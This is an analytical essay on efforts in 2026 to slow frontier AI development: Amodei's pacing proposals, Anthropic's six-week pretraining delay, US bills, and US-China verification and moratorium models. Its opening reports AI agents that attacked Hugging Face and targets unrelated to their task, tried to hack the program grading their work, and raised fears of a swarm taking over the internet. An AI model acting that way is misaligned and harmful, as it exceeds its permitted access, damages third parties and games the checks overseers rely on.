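Around the same time, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. In September, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. In the ChinaTalk discussion *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that these events,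 combined with public anger about data centres, had suddenly given AI safety a much larger audience.

Amodei published his essay that month and gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI had begun to help build better AI. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then.

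His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

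Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, agreed that development needed to slow down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported something weaker. A Google scientist commenting on the July statement listed him among the leaders who wanted the ability to slow down. President Trump opposed a slowdown.

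Outsiders soon received better evidence about the pace of progress, though much of it stayed secret. Four researchers from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. They reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors.

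Under the July version of Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable if the pace of progress doubles, AI research by AI is a plausible cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. METR's best estimate was that the pace had doubled, but its range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and it covered only one kind of task. So even with eleven weeks of inside access, METR couldn't determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

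### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model against theft and make it behave more reliably as people intend. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable.

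UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It continued smaller research projects, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied in January.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI systems should become. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other companies to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that they named no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcer. Anthropic had struggled to tell whether its models had crossed much more specific thresholds, so a limit this vague would be very hard to apply.

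Two groups estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The project is a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay in superintelligence's arrival in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
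|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's case) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

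The six-week delay gains little because the rest of the research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than 2 to 3 days. A waiting period gains more because it applies again to each new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both groups used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If their estimates are roughly right, even a 60-day wait would gain far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

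The six-week delay could be worth far more than three days if Anthropic used it to prevent the theft of its model. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic may have lost considerable ground to competitors for a measure that barely slowed the industry as a whole.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knew when pretraining was originally due to start, only Anthropic will know when it does start, and Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same problem, because the company decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt, and what counts as capabilities research. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026)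 wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between models, while another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public announcement.

This matters beyond Anthropic's reputation, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden progress can make pacing collapse at moderate levels of risk. METR's staff could in principle check the dates and the 14-day waits, and Anthropic has said it is giving six of them employee-like access. But, as Mother Jones observes, their access depends on the company's decisions. Because Anthropic can end that access, they are in a weaker position than the official in Törbel, who kept half of each fine.

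### Greed, deadlines, rivals and evidence

By their own accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up something valuable, which suggests that greed alone did not drive them. Amodei says that Anthropic held back a powerful model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. OpenAI said in September that it would not list its shares that year while it continued its safety work. Both companies kept selling new products, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay.

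Responsible practices can also be profitable, and even a greedy company would adopt them as long as they attracted staff or customers. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into the race to superintelligence by racing there itself, and that it could still set an example from second place.

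Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company announced the delay eleven days later. According to Tech Trenches, it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, which counts against the idea that short-term concern about the listing led it to hide its caution until it had sold the shares. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pause, because Tech Trenches also reports that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

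The timing of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 is consistent with opportunism, but it would look much the same without it. Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that each warning came near a product launch or a financing event. But a busy company has many of these, and if it had twelve, scattered at random through a year, more than half of all days would fall within eleven days of one.

Competitive pressure fits the retreat of February 2026 better. OpenAI and Anthropic have different leaders and reputations, yet less than a year apart both adopted commitments that depended on what rivals did, as a structural explanation would predict. But the pressure came mostly from losses the companies expected. Anthropic said it had met the ASL-3 standard alone at reasonable cost, and that the race it feared had not yet arisen.

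Competitive pressure also helps to explain the size of the sacrifices. Anthropic gave up about a week in 2025, perhaps four months with Mythos and then six weeks, which is roughly as much time as a company can lose if its lead is a few months. It did what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, using up some of its advantage without choosing to fall far behind. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggested why even a conscientious leader might act this way. If you think things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when you build AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet, and the rival may believe the same about you.

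Competitive pressure had not eased when the companies changed direction in the autumn of 2026, so it can't explain the change. The man who thought a pause pointless in 2023 was calling for a slowdown three years later, with rivals still close behind. By then there was new evidence about how fast AI was improving and what badly controlled agents would do. Public opinion had also shifted, so it is hard to tell whether the companies had changed their minds or were responding to the public. Hume would have expected the Hugging Face attack to matter more than years of abstract warnings, because it made the danger vivid.

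New evidence best explains why the companies wanted to slow down, and competition best explains why they did so little about it. Greed and the listing may have shaped the timing and the presentation. This ranking relies on a record that two companies mostly wrote themselves, so it could easily change if their internal documents came out.

### How a law could stop punishing care

Suppose two AI companies are each considering three months of extra testing. A company that waits alone loses 10 units of profit because customers go to its rival, but if both wait, each loses only 2. A company that values the testing at 5 units will refuse to wait alone but support a law that makes both wait, because the law cuts its loss from 10 units to 2. The head of an AI company can therefore be sincere in asking for regulation even if he doesn't stop on his own.

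As of December 2026, American state laws do only a little of this. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must report critical incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

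These laws change what companies disclose. OpenAI, for instance, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the rules in California and the European Union. The audits may eventually help rivals trust each other. But none of the three laws forces a developer to slow down, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company the New York law covers. Such a fine would do little to deter a developer that could earn $50 million by skipping a precaution.

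Members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by early December, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
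- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

A rule that covers only releases would leave companies free to race with the models they use internally, including by using them to build better AI, which is what worried Amodei in September. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with that, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei feared a disaster could become possible in six to twelve months.

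Amodei's proposal includes government testing, evaluators inside companies, and the power to block releases and internal training. He would also make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes.

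Anthropic had been less demanding in private. In October the press published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the government stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, but two days after the full text appeared, Anthropic said it would revise that part. A company can sincerely want a law that binds its rivals and still lobby for a weak one, because it must obey the law too.

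### Whether rules protect the companies that ask for them

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules for its own benefit. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought the company's leaders were sincere. But a well-meant rule can still keep competitors out. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, they take 0.5 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $500 million.

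In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest five tests for any new policy. Two of these are that it should not systematically put cautious developers at a disadvantage, and that it should not create a regulator that is open to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. These aims can conflict, since a rule strict enough to protect cautious developers may be too expensive for newcomers. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as New York does.

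Waiting periods affect competition differently from paperwork, and their effect depends on how the law defines a new model. If the law counted a model as new only when it surpassed every other model in the industry, the leader would have to wait while its followers carried on, and its lead would shrink. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, followers would have to wait too, and the leader could stay ahead. Rousseau's suspicion of laws that make an existing advantage permanent therefore applies much more to the second definition.

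Even a rule that benefits a large company may be worth having. DuPont was well placed to profit from the ban on CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering anyway. A harder problem is that Congress can remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful only among the companies it governs. If American developers wait 90 days and Chinese developers don't, the American developers still lose ground.

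## The United States and China: restraint without a common authority

No government stands above the United States and China, and Hobbes would have compared them to gladiators watching each other. Together they have most of the resources needed to build frontier AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15.

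### The replies to Amodei

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei published his first essay. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, his reason was that "the Chinese won't pause".

On 13 September reporters in Ireland asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he accepted there could be guardrails, but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that "won't happen". The next day he called the effort to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

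Amodei wanted to slow AI development without letting China catch up. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Chinese officials and newspapers responded mostly to this part of his essay. According to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

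Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei's plan does not easily resolve this problem. When a country asks its rival to slow down while restricting that rival's access to chips, the request is hard to distinguish from an attempt to win.

### What was agreed in Washington and Shenzhen

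Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. On 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. That day Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the country was at least a year ahead, perhaps two, and that a leader doesn't open up its work to others.

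The incident channel is modest but useful. If runaway agents like those that attacked Hugging Face had hit a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had sent them. Neither country gives up anything by responding through the channel, so neither has much reason to cheat.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions. The Chinese written account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

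Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, telling CNBC that both sides had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Washington had not yet published a written account when The Straits Times reported on the talks.

Xi's phrase could cover a company's research as well as an army, whereas Bessent's covers only the start of major operations. Bessent's version also leaves unclear how much human involvement is required, since an officer who approves a thousand targets in a minute is, in a sense, involved. Still, it goes further than the two countries' November 2024 agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a war for him, so both promises were easy to make.

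### From banning bioweapons to a full pause

Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps. Within it he described four levels of agreement, which DT Next lists from the most feasible to the least:

1. Ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping users to make them.
2. Test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
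3. Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.
4. Substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or pause it.

The ban requires very little of either government. Neither gains if a chatbot helps a terrorist, and each can check the other's public models by asking them for such help. A secret state laboratory could still break the ban, as Soviet biologists broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

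Joint testing is more burdensome, because it takes time and requires a developer to let outsiders examine a model it hasn't released. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as passing. And a company could still use an untested model internally.

A limit on the speed of AI development would apply to work done inside the companies. Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage, and compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country enough to deter an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more AI, unlike more missiles, may never stop being useful, which weakens the comparison.

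A full pause gives up the most and also makes cheating more rewarding. Suppose AI could make five years' worth of progress in one year, and a treaty limits it to two years' worth. A country that secretly runs at full speed for six months gains a year and a half on a rival that complies. Under a complete pause, the same six months would gain it two and a half years, which is more than the American lead by Trump's account.

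Some people in the industry also doubt that a pause could last. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" there, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. That may well be true over a century, but it might still be possible to delay a technology for five years.

### What inspectors could and couldn't see

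Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It works best on large, scarce things, so advanced chips and the biggest data centres are the natural place to start. But as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express puts it, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a precedent for limiting an agreement to what countries can verify. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which they couldn't. An AI treaty on the same pattern would at first cover chips and released models but leave out research inside companies, which is where recursive self-improvement happens.

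AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading AI companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. A company would find it hard to hide a large project from inspectors with that much access. The proposal requires political will but no new technology.

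Even so, a speed limit would work only if someone could measure the speed. METR's estimate from inside Anthropic was too rough to show whether a company was keeping to a limit of, say, double the earlier pace.

Inspectors at known companies might also miss a secret project elsewhere, which would need undeclared chips. China has more reason to worry about such cheating than the United States does, because the United States has far more computing capacity to hide, though Americans tend to worry about Chinese cheating. If each country hid a tenth of its capacity, China would be hiding 1.5 per cent of the world's total and the United States 7.5 per cent, which is half as much as China has altogether.

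Inspection also exposes secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty and acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information through verification and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The paper argues that the treaty is still worth having because racing is more dangerous. Trump, who doesn't want to open up American work while it is ahead, would probably refuse to give up the lead.

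*Donald Trump respinge apelurile pentru încetinirea dezvoltării AI* (Sfrijan, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks a US-China deal would need strict verification that could take years to build. He and AI Frontiers may both be right. Inspectors could start work at declared companies fairly soon, but tools that check a rival's computing without revealing its secrets need more research. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, wants the government to use its AI dialogue with China to begin preparing verification measures. The Center for American Progress suggests that the two countries also agree in advance what kind of threat would make them slow down. Hume's reasoning supports starting early, since people make better promises about a danger while it is still some way off.

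### When a moratorium would serve both countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) that self-interest alone could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. They model a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control and ruining both countries, whereas a pausing country that wins has safe AI. Pausing in this model means developing AI slowly and carefully rather than banning it permanently, so one of the countries still wins even if both pause.

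A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A catastrophe is worth −C to each country. If W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C is the loss from defeat to catastrophe divided by the gain from defeat to victory.

The chance of winning depends on the frontrunner's lead and on how uncertain the technology is, which the model measures with a number σ. Racing against a rival that pauses works like adding 0.15 to a country's position. When σ is 0.1 and the countries are level, that raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. A country should answer a pause with a pause if

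C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

where L is its chance of losing when both make the same choice. With W at 1 and the countries level, the right-hand side is about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is the better reply only when C is above 8.9. The next table gives the results for level countries and for a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2, along with the names that Roussel and colleagues give to the four "worlds".

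| What happens | Level countries | Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | – | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust (Trust) | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The Trust world is a stag hunt, like Carlsmith's example, and the trust needed to pause depends heavily on C. If C is 2, a country should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will too. If C is 5, 20 per cent is enough.

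A smaller prize makes restraint easier. When the prize, W, is 0.7, the two cutoffs for level countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty also helps, because a country that races is less sure of winning. The New Indian Express points out that Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" sets W at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

The same article describes Amodei's essay as a plan for the Subversion world, in which the leader slows down and uses export controls to stop the laggard from taking advantage. It objects that the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The model supports this objection, since the value of C at which the laggard will pause rises from 1.6 towards 4.2 as the lead grows. This is because a country that is losing anyway has less to lose by risking a catastrophe.

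But a larger lead also makes the laggard less likely to win the gamble. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts its chance of overtaking a pausing leader from 38 to 8 per cent. So chip controls are a poor way to persuade China to pause, though they might make its refusal less dangerous.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that both governments accept the 15 per cent figure. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. If a government thought the risk was only 1.5 per cent, with everything else unchanged and the two countries level, C would have to be about 25 for that government to respond to the other's pause by pausing too.

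Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is taking the danger more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a trend in public concern may be a poor guide to what the person in charge will do. They also acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor making one choice, although a president facing an election may prefer policies that are bad for the country in the long run.

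### The case for keeping the lead

Some opponents of a pause take the danger of AI very seriously. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, wrote on 30 November that stopping it would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports both his view and that of Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI outright.

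Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack governments and companies, and strengthen its army, and that more capable AI would let it do all this more thoroughly. Amodei adds that projects linked to the party would run safety risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he hopes a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits.

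Anyone who thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction should set C at 0 in the Leuven model, and would then always race when the countries are level. There is some reason to think defeat could be that bad, because a dictatorship with AI police and soldiers would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order, and so could last a very long time.

The claim that an American lead would prevent accidents is less convincing, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a "lead" means. A better model can't produce drones without minerals, factories, energy and engineers. A lead could also start a war, even though it is supposed to make slowing down safe. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American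 companies were close to a decisive system, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Some evidence supports the prediction that China would cheat. In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. China's commerce ministry replied that the charge was groundless and that many AI companies use distillation. But copying models when no treaty forbids it is different from breaking a treaty. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better precedent for the pessimists because it did violate a treaty, although that treaty had no inspectors.

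The last objection is that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a tyrant. It would need the power to shut down a data centre anywhere, including in countries that hadn't agreed to the pause, and it could leave a few running for its own use. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has a similar worry on a smaller scale, that limits agreed by a handful of powerful companies in one country would concentrate power further.

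This is a strong argument against creating a world authority to enforce a permanent ban. It is much weaker against the lower levels of agreement, which two countries could maintain by inspecting each other, without a ruler over either. The penalty for cheating would be that the other side stopped complying too. Such an agreement could easily collapse, as Kant expected of any league of states, but it couldn't oppress anyone.

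### Distrust, disbelief, ambition and short terms

On the American side, the biggest obstacle in 2026 was probably disbelief in the dangers of AI. Distrust of China can't fully explain Trump's position, because he thought the United States was one to two years ahead. A president who feared losing control of AI could have used six months of that lead to work on safety and still been ahead. Trump refused to slow down at all and said the dangers wouldn't happen. Distrust would explain more if the lead was smaller than he claimed, and WYSO notes that by some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones.

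Chinese leaders talk about the dangers more readily, but they often mean the dangers of AI in foreign hands. The Korea Times reports that talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners have focused on financial stability and misuse by malicious actors, and argues that they should also cover loss of control. Each government seems to fear the other's AI more than the technology itself. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have discussed Anthropic's idea of a verified pause that would bind both countries, so the argument is at least known in China.

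Ambition is harder to judge, because a country that wants to dominate and one that fears being dominated will both say they must stay ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever first builds something like human-level AI will win. In Lee's more defensive account, each country wants to make sure the other can't cut off its technology. Neither president has offered equal, verified limits, which would help distinguish the two motives because a frightened country should be interested and an ambitious one should refuse.

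Short political terms only partly explain why restraint is difficult. Trump has two years left in office, so he would take on the burden of a verification system that might be finished under his successor. Xi faces no such deadline, so if elections were the main problem, China should have been much keener on restraint than the United States. But the Chinese replies in September contained attacks on the chip controls and no offer to slow Chinese companies.

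Distrust would matter far more if both governments believed in the danger, because they would then be bargaining over inspections and limits on the pace of AI development. But they would also need less trust to agree, as the fall from 79 to 20 per cent in the Leuven model illustrates. The promises about nuclear weapons and military operations fit this, since the two countries made them despite their rivalry and without any verification, though neither gave up much. A serious accident would be a better test. If both governments were badly frightened and still couldn't agree because neither would admit the other's inspectors, distrust would prove to be the deeper obstacle.
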